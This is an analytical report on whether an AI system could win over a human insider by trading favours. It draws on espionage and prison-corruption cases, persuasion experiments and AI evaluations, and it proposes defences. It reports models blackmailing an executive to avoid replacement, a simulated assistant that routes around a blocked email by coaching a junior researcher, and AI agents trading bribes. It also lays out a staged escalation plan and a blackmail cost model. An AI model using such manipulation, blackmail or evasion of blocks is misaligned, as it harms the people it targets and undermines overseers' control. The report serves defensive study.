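*Using little blue pills to fight terrorism* (Warrick, 2008), written for the Washington Post, describes how CIA officers in Afghanistan won over tribal leaders and warlords by offering tools, toys, school equipment, travel visas, medicine, tooth extractions and operations for sick relatives. One officer gave four Viagra pills to an ageing chieftain with four wives. When the officer returned four days later, the chieftain told him about Taliban movements and supply routes, then asked for more pills.

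Jamie Smith, a veteran of CIA operations there, said cash could be a poor choice because an informant with $1,000 will buy "the shiniest junk he can find", and his neighbours will guess where the money came from. He may then be killed, and even if he survives, he is no longer useful. Smith advised meeting the informant's personal needs in ways that leave little or no trace. Robert Baer, a retired CIA officer, said that American officers commonly offered medical care to potential informants and their families, and he remembered offering one man a heart bypass.

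These are anecdotes, mostly from anonymous officers, and nobody counted the favours that failed. Unlike an engineer at an AI developer, the chieftains expected somebody to pay for their cooperation. Many also lived where the drugs were generally unavailable, so their legitimate alternatives were poor, whereas the engineer can take her son to a hospital.

### Drawing pens for Oleg

CIA histories describe agents who had more to lose. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, gave the CIA military secrets until his arrest in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed him the next year. Royden (2003) tells the story from the agency's files in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*.

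Tolkachev volunteered to spy before the CIA had done him any favours. He approached Americans in Moscow for more than a year before the CIA agreed to talk to him, and he said that the Soviet state's treatment of his wife's parents was a key reason for his decision. In 1980 he asked for rock music for his teenage son, Oleg, and the CIA supplied seven cassettes. He later requested a Walkman, drawing pencils, special pens and ink, and books on architecture, which Oleg was studying. He also asked for medicines and foreign razor blades for himself. Royden ranks the wish to help Oleg high among Tolkachev's reasons for continuing to spy.

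He was also very well paid. For 1979, the CIA agreed to give him a salary equal to the US president's, with more in later years. It kept most of the money in an account for him, partly because it feared that unusual spending would start an investigation. By the end of 1983 the account held over a million dollars. When he received more than 100,000 roubles in December 1979, he said he didn't really need the money and wanted it as proof that the CIA valued his work. But he did buy a car and a country house.

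The spy was motivated by conviction and money as well as favours, so nobody can say how much the favours mattered. But he still wanted them when he was rich. He could have bought Western music on Moscow's black market, but he didn't want the bother of finding it. An operator may likewise ask the AI system in front of her for something because it is convenient, even when she could get it elsewhere.

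Objects also left physical evidence, which advice would not. The CIA worried that owning the cassettes could be dangerous, and it withheld English-language materials for Oleg because his father would have had to explain where they came from.

Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began selling secrets to the CIA in 1953, needed money to support a wife and a mistress. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal, argues that Popov also spied because his CIA handler reminded him of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime. Burkett urges recruiters to look beyond money, and notes that the agency's wartime predecessor told its recruiters, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. He says that help with a visa or advice on a minor problem can create a sense of obligation, which the recruiter then builds on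 in stages. His evidence consists of psychology experiments and selected cases, and he doesn't compare agents who received favours with agents who didn't.

Even Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer best known for spying for money, may have given up his most valuable secrets in exchange for protection. He went to the Soviet embassy in 1985 to sell some information for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, wrote in his memoir that he promised to protect Ames, but said he could do so only if he knew which KGB officers might inform on him. By his account, Ames then wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union. Only the KGB could have offered that protection. However, Cherkashin had reason to play up his own skill, and Ames went on to collect an estimated $2.7 million.

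### 209 American spies

The best statistics come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they began. In the study, "divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause, and "ingratiation" means the wish to please someone.

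| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Intercepted before passing any information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Received nothing, among those whose payment is known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Strongest motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Strongest motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Strongest motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Strongest motive: ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |

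The third row includes people who wanted money but never received it, so it doesn't show that cash is unnecessary for most modern spies. Of the 94 people who received nothing, the authorities intercepted 46 before they could hand over information and collect any money. Many of the would-be spies of the 1980s were young servicemen who wanted money and failed to get it. Another 24 of the 94 acted from conviction and didn't ask for payment.

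That leaves 24 people, or 14 per cent of the 172 whose payment is known. Anyone won over by favours alone would most likely be among them, but so would people who spied unpaid for other reasons. Some of the 78 who took money may also have received favours.

The unpaid share also rose because the mix of offences changed. In the first two periods, about 95 per cent of the cases were classic espionage, in which someone passes secrets to a foreign government. In the third, only 78 per cent were, and the rest included leaks to the press, which rarely bring payment.

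A few new cases can change these figures a lot. Herbig's previous edition, from 2008, reported that 80 per cent of spies since 1990 had received nothing and that apparently nobody had been paid since 2000, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A month before that edition appeared, the FBI arrested Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who had taken both money and favours.

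Bergersen's recruiter was Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for a Chinese official. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling. He also raised the possibility of a partnership in a consulting firm. A hidden camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by the wish to please Kuo and, perhaps equally important, the hope of a better career.

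Ingratiation was the strongest motive for only 19 of the 209 people. It was more often one motive among several, and in the latest period it played some part for 22 of the 67 people, about a third. But the person they wanted to please was often a husband, lover or friend, so the category covers much more than repaying a recruiter's favours.

Herbig's coders inferred motives from press reports, court papers and other public sources, and Herbig calls their judgements subjective. The figures may exaggerate the wish to please, because spies tend to describe their actions as helping someone, which is more comfortable than calling them betrayal. The figures may also undercount favours, because a cash payment is more likely to appear in an indictment than useful advice is.

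Patient recruitment by an outsider was also less common than spy stories suggest. Of these people, 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30.

### How investigators caught them

Herbig also recorded how these spies were exposed, as far as public sources reveal it. Surveillance accounts for 32 per cent of the 258 mentions of methods, tips for 28 per cent, confessions for 9 per cent, and telephone taps and offers to sell secrets for about 7 per cent each. Financial analysis is one of several methods grouped in the remaining 17 per cent, alongside police searches, suspicious polygraph results and documents captured in Iraq. Herbig describes it as analysis of someone already under suspicion.

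Individual cases are consistent with this. Ames bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash and a $40,000 Jaguar on a salary below $70,000. His spending helped expose him, according to Burkett, but he had been spying for nine years when he was arrested. Tolkachev's purchases apparently played no part in his downfall. A dismissed CIA officer almost certainly betrayed him, and Ames also gave Tolkachev's name to the KGB. The FBI found Bergersen by following Kuo, whose name was in another suspect's address book.

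Financial analysis may have mattered more than these sources suggest, because the authorities hide their methods. The cases also began before continuous vetting replaced periodic reinvestigation, so they can't show how well today's automated checks work.

An AI system's favours would avoid some of the traces that exposed these spies. A human recruiter has to meet or contact the spy, which gives investigators someone to follow and calls to intercept. The system's conversation with the engineer during a work session looks like part of her job. But her employer can record everything the system says to her, while no counterintelligence service could expect a complete record of what the KGB said to its spies.

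These figures cover only exposed spies. If paying a spy makes discovery more likely, for instance because the money has to change hands, the figures under-represent people who worked for favours, by an unknown amount.

### Cases since 2015

The most useful newer study, by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, examined 70 people convicted of spying in 20 EU countries between 2008 and 2024, and found that Russia had recruited two-thirds of them, according to bb.lv's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026). More than half were paid, but recruiters also appealed to their egos, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. A researcher told Science Norway that the known cases are only "the tip of the iceberg".

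Many of these people weren't insiders. The most common method was taking photographs, for example of military transports, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. FOI also describes "disposable" spies, whom a foreign service uses for a single task. Like the insiders who answer criminals' advertisements, they often do it for money, and they may not know who they are working for.

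The newer evidence for the United States is mainly individual cases. BISI's *US–Russia Espionage Dynamics amid the War in Ukraine* mentions Chinese operatives who offered American service members money online. It also mentions a retired Army officer who pleaded guilty in July 2025 to sharing intelligence about the war in Ukraine through a dating app. Neither the European study nor these cases suggest that favours have replaced cash.

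### An AI system in the recruiter's place

An AI system lacks much of what a foreign intelligence service can offer. It has no homeland to inspire loyalty, and in Herbig's latest period divided loyalties were the leading motive almost as often as money. It has no embassy where a volunteer can turn up, and it can't promise a new life abroad. The CIA planned to smuggle Tolkachev and his family out of the Soviet Union if he was in danger, but his wife and son wanted to stay and he refused to go without them. An AI system also can't provide surgery such as a heart bypass, though it can suggest that someone needs one.

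An AI could use some human handlers' methods with little change. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for 15 years, became emotionally dependent on the handlers he wrote letters to. In March 2000, after a missed contact, he complained of their silence and called his years of spying "a long and lonely time". People can evidently become quite attached through text alone, at least when they believe they are writing to a person.

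Personal crises matter too. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder 2017), a CIA psychologist's account of espionage and leaking, names three conditions that lead people to spy: a vulnerable personality, a crisis, and a safe customer for their secrets. Some intelligence services create a crisis in the life of a target's relative and then offer spying as the way out. An AI system wouldn't have to create one, since operators already tell it about their illnesses and debts. But Wilder considers all three conditions necessary, so most people with a sick child, for example, would still be poor targets.

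Some people already want AI to do part of a recruiter's job. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the American think tank SCSP, argues that an accountable person must still make the final decision to recruit someone or give an agent a task. A scheming system would make those decisions itself.

An AI system's clearest advantages would be time and cheap expertise. The CIA met Tolkachev a little over 20 times in about five years, and heavy KGB surveillance sometimes forced its officers to cancel a meeting. An AI system can talk to an operator every working day. In January 1985 Tolkachev had so many personal requests that he suggested hiring somebody full-time to handle them, at his own expense. An AI system couldn't have bought the pens he wanted, but it could have answered his medical questions and helped his son Oleg with architecture and English for almost nothing.

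## How small favours can grow into a security breach

An AI system that talks to the engineer every working day could start with requests so small that refusing them would seem rude, rather than immediately asking for access to a server. In escalation, accepted favours and requests grow from harmless to damaging. The table divides this sequence into six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What changes for the engineer | What would stop the sequence |
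|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | The system fixes her code and explains a tax form | Habit: she brings it more of her problems | Good help from another source |
| Unusually generous help | It names her son's disease | Gratitude | A colleague takes over its access requests |
| Harmless request | It asks her to rerun a failed job before lunch | Self-image: she sees herself as someone who helps it | Requests go to a shared queue instead of a private chat |
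| Minor rule broken | She approves a routine request without the written reason | The rule starts to seem optional | The approval form rejects an empty field |
| A fact worth hiding | An audit is due, and she would have to explain the missing reasons | Fear of exposure | She can report a small lapse without punishment |
| Damaging request | It asks for a server it has no reason to use | Refusing now seems risky too | A second approver whom the system hasn't helped |

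The first three stages also occur in honest work with systems that have no hidden aim, so an employer can't treat them as misconduct. At the fourth stage the operator breaks a rule, and this is the first event a simple check can catch without accusing innocent people. Most operators who get help from an AI will never reach this stage.

### Gene Palmer and the paintings

In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, cut their way out of Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Gene Palmer, a guard who had worked there for more than 27 years, had known them for at least five, according to the Associated Press' *Prison guard* (2015). This timeline of his role in the escape comes from that report and the court papers described in ABC News' *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools*.

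| Date | What Palmer did |
|---|---|
| About 2013 | Bought paint for Sweat at a craft shop |
| Not stated | Bought Matt paint and brushes twice, and accepted paintings from him |
| November 2014 to June 2015 | Supplied pliers and a screwdriver on four occasions |
| Not stated | Let Sweat onto the catwalk behind the cells to alter the wiring, so that the prisoners could cook more easily |
| 30 May 2015 | Carried Matt a package of frozen minced beef from Joyce Mitchell, who worked in the prison's tailor shop |
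| After the escape on 6 June | Burned some of the paintings and buried others |

Matt also told Palmer about other prisoners' offences. Such information is useful to a guard, much as a ghostwritten security analysis would be to the engineer. Neither the paintings nor the information would have appeared in a bank record.

Mitchell told investigators that she had hidden hacksaw blades in the meat. The district attorney said he had no reason to think Palmer knew about the blades or the escape plan, and he didn't connect the pliers with the escape, because the prisoners had used them for the paintings. Delivering the meat therefore did far more damage than supplying the pliers, though it may have seemed the smaller favour to Palmer, who never had to decide whether to help two murderers escape.

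An AI system's last request could look just as trivial to the engineer, such as copying a configuration file. Training people to resist temptation doesn't help if they can't see what they are being tempted to do. Someone has to check what is being handed over, just as someone needed to open the package at Clinton.

Palmer pleaded guilty and received six months in jail and a $5,000 fine. The paintings may not explain much of what he did. According to Adirondack Life (2015), he had shown a visiting writer around the prison years earlier and described a place where staff and prisoners often bent or broke the written rules. A guard who worked in such a place for decades might have carried the meat for a prisoner who had never given him anything.

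### Joyce Mitchell's separate role

Mitchell supervised Matt and Sweat in the tailor shop, and her case follows the six stages more closely. CNN's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell's confession* (2015) summarises the statements she gave as part of her guilty plea. Within a month, Matt asked her to phone his daughter to check that a painting had arrived. Mitchell knew this was wrong but made the call. In November she asked him for a portrait of her children and agreed to buy him boxing gloves in return. She also gave him two pairs of glasses with built-in lights, which he said were for painting at night. The portrait wasn't ready in time for her wedding anniversary, but she kept bringing him food.

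Mitchell has given different reasons for supplying the tools. In her confession, she said that Matt first told her he needed them to make picture frames, and that she kept helping after she learned about the hole in the wall. *Prison Worker Joyce Mitchell Claims Sexual Abuse by Jailbreak Inmate* (Fowler, 2015) describes a later interview in which she said she had refused to bring tools until Matt threatened to hurt her husband, who also worked at the prison. She also accused Matt of sexual assault. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, concluded that Mitchell had improper sexual relationships with both men, according to *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico* (Virtanen, 2016).

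Favours were only part of what influenced Mitchell. She said she had enjoyed the men's attention and the thought of a different life. An AI system could also offer attention, but it couldn't physically corner someone in a workshop.

Mitchell also backed out of some of what Matt asked. He wanted her to phone a contact and pretend to confirm a doctor's appointment, but she started to dial several times and hung up before it rang. An insider who stops at the last stage can still limit the damage. On the night of the escape, Mitchell was supposed to meet the men with a car, but she had a panic attack and went to hospital. They already had the tools, so she couldn't prevent the escape, but without a car they got no further than the nearby woods. Police killed Matt after 20 days and caught Sweat two days later.

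Two years later another woman in the same tailor shop, Denise Prell, began a relationship with a prisoner. She smuggled in beef jerky, sweets and cash, according to BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018). This time an officer noticed her odd behaviour, and police arrested her within months. The prison service had chosen Prell to advise the actress who played Mitchell in a television series about the escape. The Inspector General recommended more training for civilian staff on how prisoners manipulate people, but Prell's case suggests that knowing what happened to Mitchell isn't much protection.

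### Four hundred missed checks

Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* reports that the Inspector General's office interviewed more than 170 witnesses and found that officers at the front gate had not been searching employees' bags. Mitchell said she was nervous when she first brought in cookies and brownies, but nobody ever stopped her. A single search could have ended the smuggling while she was still bringing in only food.

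Sweat spent about 85 nights out of his cell, exploring tunnels and cutting through pipes. Guards should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, and one proper check would have exposed him. In March 2015, officers searched Matt's small cell and missed a hole about 18 inches wide in the back wall, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that officials had been looking into Mitchell's relationship with Sweat since at least February but had not interviewed relevant witnesses.

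If each of the 400 bed checks had an independent 1 per cent chance of being done properly, the chance that all of them would fail would be about 1.8 per cent. They all failed, most likely because they weren't independent. Guards shared a habit of skipping their rounds, and the prisoners chose a night when the guard on duty was known for it. An AI developer could have the same problem if ten people review a system's requests but all ten have come to trust it. Adding a reviewer who has never used the system would give more protection than adding another who relies on it every day.

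### Gifts to guards at Green Haven

Before Clinton, favours had also grown at Green Haven, another maximum-security prison in New York. The New York State Commission of Investigation's *Corruption and Abuses in the Correctional System* (1981) examined Green Haven from 1972 onwards. After the 1971 riot at Attica prison, officials cared most about keeping the peace, and staff ignored rules to avoid trouble. Staff did small favours for prisoners, then larger ones, and guards began to expect cash and gifts in return, as well as calm.

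Prisoners and their friends gave guards colour televisions, microwave ovens, theatre tickets and watches worth at least $150 each. Most of these gifts earned general goodwill, which brought prisoners better jobs or cells, less thorough searches and freedom to walk around the prison. Payments for specific illegal acts were separate. This goodwill is hard to police, because a guard who searches a friend's cell a little less carefully hasn't obviously broken a rule.

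The worst favours took place outside the prison. Guards escorted prisoners on more than 1,300 trips in one year, mostly to doctors and dentists, and some guards stopped on the way to let a prisoner have a good meal or see his girlfriend. Albert Victory, who had been convicted over the killing of a police officer, paid his escorts to wait in a bar during a dental trip while he met his girlfriend in a motel room. He walked away and stayed free for more than two and a half years. In the official account, three men with shotguns and ski masks were responsible. The escorts could hardly have told the truth without admitting to the motel stop.

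Honest officers saw some of this and didn't report it. Many were demoralised, and some felt they had to do favours for prisoners to stay safe. Green Haven's superintendent wasn't surprised to hear that a prisoner had offered him jewellery, since prisoners "can't lose anything by trying". An AI system that made offers in recorded sessions would have more to lose, as long as somebody read the recordings.

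Green Haven is weaker evidence about non-monetary help than Clinton, because cash was the most common gift inside the prison. Some guards there also threatened to move a prisoner to a worse prison, far from his family, to get appliances from the family's shop. Similarly, once the engineer has learned that the system will write her analyses, she could be the one who asks for more and offers to relax a rule in exchange.

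### Experiments on growing requests

Prison cases come to light because they went wrong, so they can't show how often a small favour leads to a large one. Experiments can compare people who were asked for a small favour first with people who weren't.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic test of whether small favours lead to larger ones in 1966. They phoned Californian housewives with a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked whether a team of five or six men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards and listing the contents. Of those who had answered the questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had not been called before. In a second experiment, 76 per cent of people who had accepted a small sign about safe driving later agreed to put a huge, ugly one in their front garden, compared with 17 per cent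 of people asked only about the big sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that doing a small favour changes how people see themselves.

Later studies found much smaller effects. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled 15 years of this research and found only a weak effect on average. Nearly half the studies found no effect or one in the opposite direction.

The method may also work when a machine uses it. Lee and Liang found a strong effect when a robot made a small request and then a larger one, according to *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023). Büttner and colleagues tested the reverse order. People who refuse an extreme request often agree to a modest one afterwards, because they feel they should repay the other person's concession. The researchers stopped passers-by in a German town, and 102 of them agreed to talk to a humanoid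 robot. The robot asked 53 of them to help foreign students for two hours a week for two years, and asked those who refused to help at a single event instead. It asked the other 49 only about the single event.

| | Both requests | Small request only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to two years | 25% | Not asked |
| Agreed to the single event | 17% | 51% |
| Refused everything | 58% | 49% |

The extreme request didn't help the robot. In the first group, 42 per cent agreed to something, compared with 51 per cent in the second, though the difference could be chance. Surprisingly, a quarter of people agreed to the extreme request of two years, whereas at most 8 per cent had agreed to the extreme request in earlier studies with human requesters. The robot asked only whether people could imagine helping "in principle", so saying yes didn't commit them to anything.

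None of these requests was improper. Dishonesty might grow differently, because each step gives people something to feel guilty about. David Welsh and colleagues tested this in a 2015 paper on the slippery slope effect. In one experiment, people could earn money by cheating, and the reward rose over three rounds. In the last round, they cheated about twice as often as people offered the large reward without the smaller ones first. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, a newer paper on the same effect, attributes it to a loss of moral sensitivity after each violation.

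Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite for bribery in 2017. Their participants competed for contracts and could bribe a public official. In the gradual version, described by Jewish Business News, a player could invite the official to a banquet, which guaranteed an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add a holiday, which guaranteed it in all of them. In the abrupt version, the player could offer the holiday straight away at the same total cost. Across four experiments, people were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do it in one step. Köbis suggested that people who make such decisions in quick succession may prefer to act corruptly once rather than repeatedly, according to PsyPost.

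The engineer would be taking a bribe rather than giving one, as those players did. In *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task*, Bahník and Vranka (2022) offered 297 people either low bribes followed by high ones or the reverse. Starting with low bribes did not make people more likely to take bribes later. An earlier experiment, *Predictors of Bribe-Taking*, found that larger bribes were more tempting and that someone who had just taken a bribe was somewhat more likely to take the next. That link might reflect habit, or it might just be that some people are more corruptible than others.

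### One step or several

These results are compatible if moral discomfort has two parts. One part, c, is the same whenever someone knowingly breaks a rule, however minor. The other part depends on how far the act goes beyond what the person has already accepted. Suppose this second part grows with the square of the jump. Suppose also that it would be as bad as losing $40,000 if the engineer approved the server access in one jump. If she gets there in four equal jumps, the second part is one-sixteenth as bad each time, or $2,500, which makes $10,000 in total, but she also feels c four times instead of once.

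| Cost of breaking any rule (c) | Discomfort in one jump | Discomfort in four jumps |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $42,000 | $18,000 |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |

The gradual route is easier if c is below $10,000. In the bribery game c was probably high, because even the banquet was plainly a bribe. The housewives broke no rule by answering questions, so for them c was zero. Time may also matter, because the bribery game's players chose twice within minutes, while Palmer had years to get used to each favour. The numbers and the square in this model are invented, but the experiments do differ in the way it requires.

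The model also implies a defence: if an employer has a few minor rules, explains them and enforces them, breaking one feels like a real decision, and c is high. At Clinton, staff broke rules so routinely that c must have been close to zero. An organisation with hundreds of petty rules that nobody follows gets its staff used to breaking rules, which prepares them for the fourth stage.

Each extra step also gives the defender another chance to notice the scheme. If each of four steps has a 5 per cent chance of attracting attention, the chance that at least one does is about 19 per cent. A reviewer who compares a month of conversations may notice that the favours are growing, which no single session would reveal.

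### Months of conversation with an AI

An hour-long experiment can't show the effects of talking to the same system for a year. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. The heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have talked to it more. The study covers only the habit in the first stage, because the chatbot didn't ask anyone for a favour, let alone one that broke a rule.

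People did the recruiting at Clinton and Green Haven, and the robots in the experiments followed short scripts, so this evidence doesn't show whether an AI system could lead an insider through all six stages. To test part of the sequence safely, researchers could give volunteers a helpful AI assistant for several weeks and have it make gradually larger requests, ending with a request to break a rule of the experiment that is harmless to break. A comparison group would get only the final request.

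A system would also need to retain some information between sessions to escalate on purpose. A copy that starts each session afresh would have no information about the diagnosis or the missing written reasons unless the engineer mentioned them or it found the old approvals in the files. Limiting what a system can retain about its supervisors would therefore make a months-long plan harder to carry out.

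### When a favour becomes blackmail

Up to the fourth stage, the engineer can walk away and lose only the help. Once she has something to hide, leaving could cost her more. Let S be what she would lose if her secret came out, and r the amount by which she thinks obeying would reduce the chance of that. She gives in to a threat of exposure if

r × S > p′ × L + m′

The right-hand side, her expected loss plus her moral discomfort, came to $140,000 for the server access. A few missing reasons would earn her only a reprimand, which is as bad for her as losing $20,000. Even if obeying made her secret completely safe, avoiding the reprimand wouldn't be enough to make her approve the server.

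The threat of exposure might be enough to get something smaller. Suppose obeying would cut the chance of exposure by 50 percentage points, and that this lower risk of a reprimand is worth $10,000 to her. The system asks her to approve an unusual request that hardly anyone would check. She puts the expected loss and discomfort at $8,000, so she agrees. But if this approval came out, she would lose her job, which she values at $300,000. Cutting the chance of exposure by the same 50 points is now worth $150,000 to her, which is more than the $140,000 that giving server access would cost her, so she has reason to agree to that too.

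This ladder is weaker than it looks because a blackmailer can't prove it will keep quiet afterwards. If the engineer expects the threats to continue, r is small and obeying gains her little. An AI system that threatened her in a recorded session would also create evidence against itself. But it might not need to threaten her, because she knows what the recordings contain and may agree to the next request to keep anyone from looking at them.

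Neither prison case documents this kind of blackmail. Mitchell described a threat of violence against her husband, and in the Commission's account of gifts at Green Haven, it was guards who committed extortion. Palmer described trades and favours, which he tried to hide after the escape. He burned and buried the paintings, which added charges of tampering with evidence to the original ones.

An employer can stop the escalation early by making it easy to confess. If the engineer can report the missing reasons and face only an awkward half-hour, which is perhaps as bad for her as losing $1,000, she would rather do that than commit an act that is as bad for her as losing $8,000. The offer of leniency has to cover favours as well as broken rules, since she may be more ashamed of having discussed her son's illness at work than of leaving a field blank. It can't cover the server access, because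 people would then have less reason to refuse. She also has to believe the offer. Some Clinton staff, for example, refused to cooperate with the Inspector General even though they had immunity from prosecution.

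## Whether AI models make such offers

An AI system could have a good reason to trade help for an insider's cooperation even if no model has ever done it. A model could also win people over without planning to, by being useful.

### Why a system might keep people healthy

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that a superintelligent AI's treatment of people, if it cared nothing for them, would depend partly on whether it needed what they produce.

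In one of Thompson's models, the AI wants zinc that people produce, and they can neither punish it nor escape. If it takes everything, it gains S this year but only s in each later year, because people have little reason to produce more. If it takes a moderate share, it gains T every year. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1, and it values next year's gain at δ times this year's. Taking the moderate share is better if

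T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δ × s / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented values of 100 for S, 40 for T and 10 for s, the AI holds back if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson adds that even an AI that enslaved people would give them healthcare, food and education if this increased what it could take from them in the long run.

Another of the models fits the engineer better. In it, the AI has only one chance to take the zinc, so people produce just enough for themselves and leave almost nothing to steal. To get more, the AI has to give them something in advance. The engineer's approval is like zinc that nobody has produced yet, because the system can't take it before she gives it. Similarly, the system would give her the diagnosis first. But people in the model keep their promise because the AI can seize what they have if they don't. The system can't do that to the engineer,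 so it would have to rely on her gratitude and her hope of more help.

The argument also holds only if the AI is patient. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. A current model may have only months before its developer replaces it, so it would be patient only if it cared about what happened after that. The argument fails for an AI that can run and repair its own machines.

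Even a patient AI that needs people might not treat an insider as Thompson describes. An AI whose goal was a productive workforce would benefit if the engineer's son recovered, but one whose goal was to get her approvals might do better if he stayed ill and she kept needing its advice. Thompson also assumes that the AI chooses the easiest way to reach its goal, and asking for access with a plausible reason is easier than doing a favour first. The favour therefore makes sense only if she would otherwise refuse.

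### Blackmail in the 2025 tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 leading models would act against a fictional company that deployed them. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled the company's email. In the best-known version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company planned to replace Alex that day with a model with opposite goals, and that Kyle, the executive responsible, was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 9 per cent. No model misbehaved in control runs with neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

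The researchers deliberately removed the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could overrule him in time and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic reports that the models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when these were available.

These rates are poor evidence of whether models would offer favours. The scenario gave Kyle a secret to protect, but no illness or debt that Alex could help with. In a demonstration with minutes left before the shutdown, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options: accept the shutdown, threaten Kyle, tell his wife, tell all the staff, or ask Kyle to talk. It didn't consider offering him anything, and a favour would have had little time to work.

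Threats are also plainly wrong, so developers can train models not to make them, whereas medical advice offered as a favour looks like good service. How readily a model blackmails people may not predict whether it would use favours.

Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests, according to Lynch and colleagues, but newer models often recognise such tests. Anthropic said it withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent.

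### Atlas and Jenny

The summer 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues describes newer kinds of misbehaviour in simulations, including helping with fraud and secretly changing research. In the case closest to winning over an insider, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an AI assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, and another AI played all the human characters.

Atlas found files suggesting that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It told the company's leaders, who reviewed the result and stood by it. After the launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher it had earlier helped report a software bug. Atlas gave her the evidence, thanked her for believing it and promised her every document it had if she decided to act. She was afraid of losing her job but eventually asked for help with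 the wording, and Atlas drafted a question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

Atlas couldn't do something itself, so it found Jenny, who could, and supported her until she did it. But it offered her nothing for her private life. It warned her about the risks and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. She often contacted it first, and she may have acted simply because she agreed that the public should know.

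Nobody knows how often models coach people like this. Lynch and colleagues had no automated judge that could reliably detect such coaching, because each message could look reasonable by itself. They had also searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave, so the case doesn't show how models typically behave. In the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 usually behaved better.

### Favours between AI models

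Models trade favours with other AIs when a game rewards it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI players earned tokens over 20 rounds. The players elected a manager, who could reward or punish them, and they could send each other private messages. The researchers told every player to maximise its own earnings. The table shows how many private deals, typically a reward for a vote, the players offered per 100 turns.

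| Model | Unpaid manager | Manager with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

A salary of five tokens a round led three more models to offer deals. However, the players kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Telling models that the other players were human barely changed how much they contributed to the group, but that comparison didn't cover private deals.

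*SocialGym* (2026) includes a smuggling game in which AI merchants can bribe an AI sheriff. Of the bags that came with a bribe, 85 per cent held contraband, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The merchants evidently offered bribes mainly when they had something to hide, which suggests the bribes had a purpose. However, the rules of the game allowed bribery.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), AI agents ran simulated governments, and another AI judged whether each run included serious corruption. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs that did ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on how the government distributed and supervised power. These figures don't show how often agents traded favours, because the study's category of serious corruption covers abuse of authority as well as exchanges of value.

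### The missing experiment

No published test seems to have given a model the chance to offer a real person a private benefit in return for a breach of duty. Research on persuasion mostly concerns arguments. For example, in three of the four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers instructed the models to persuade people by giving them information.

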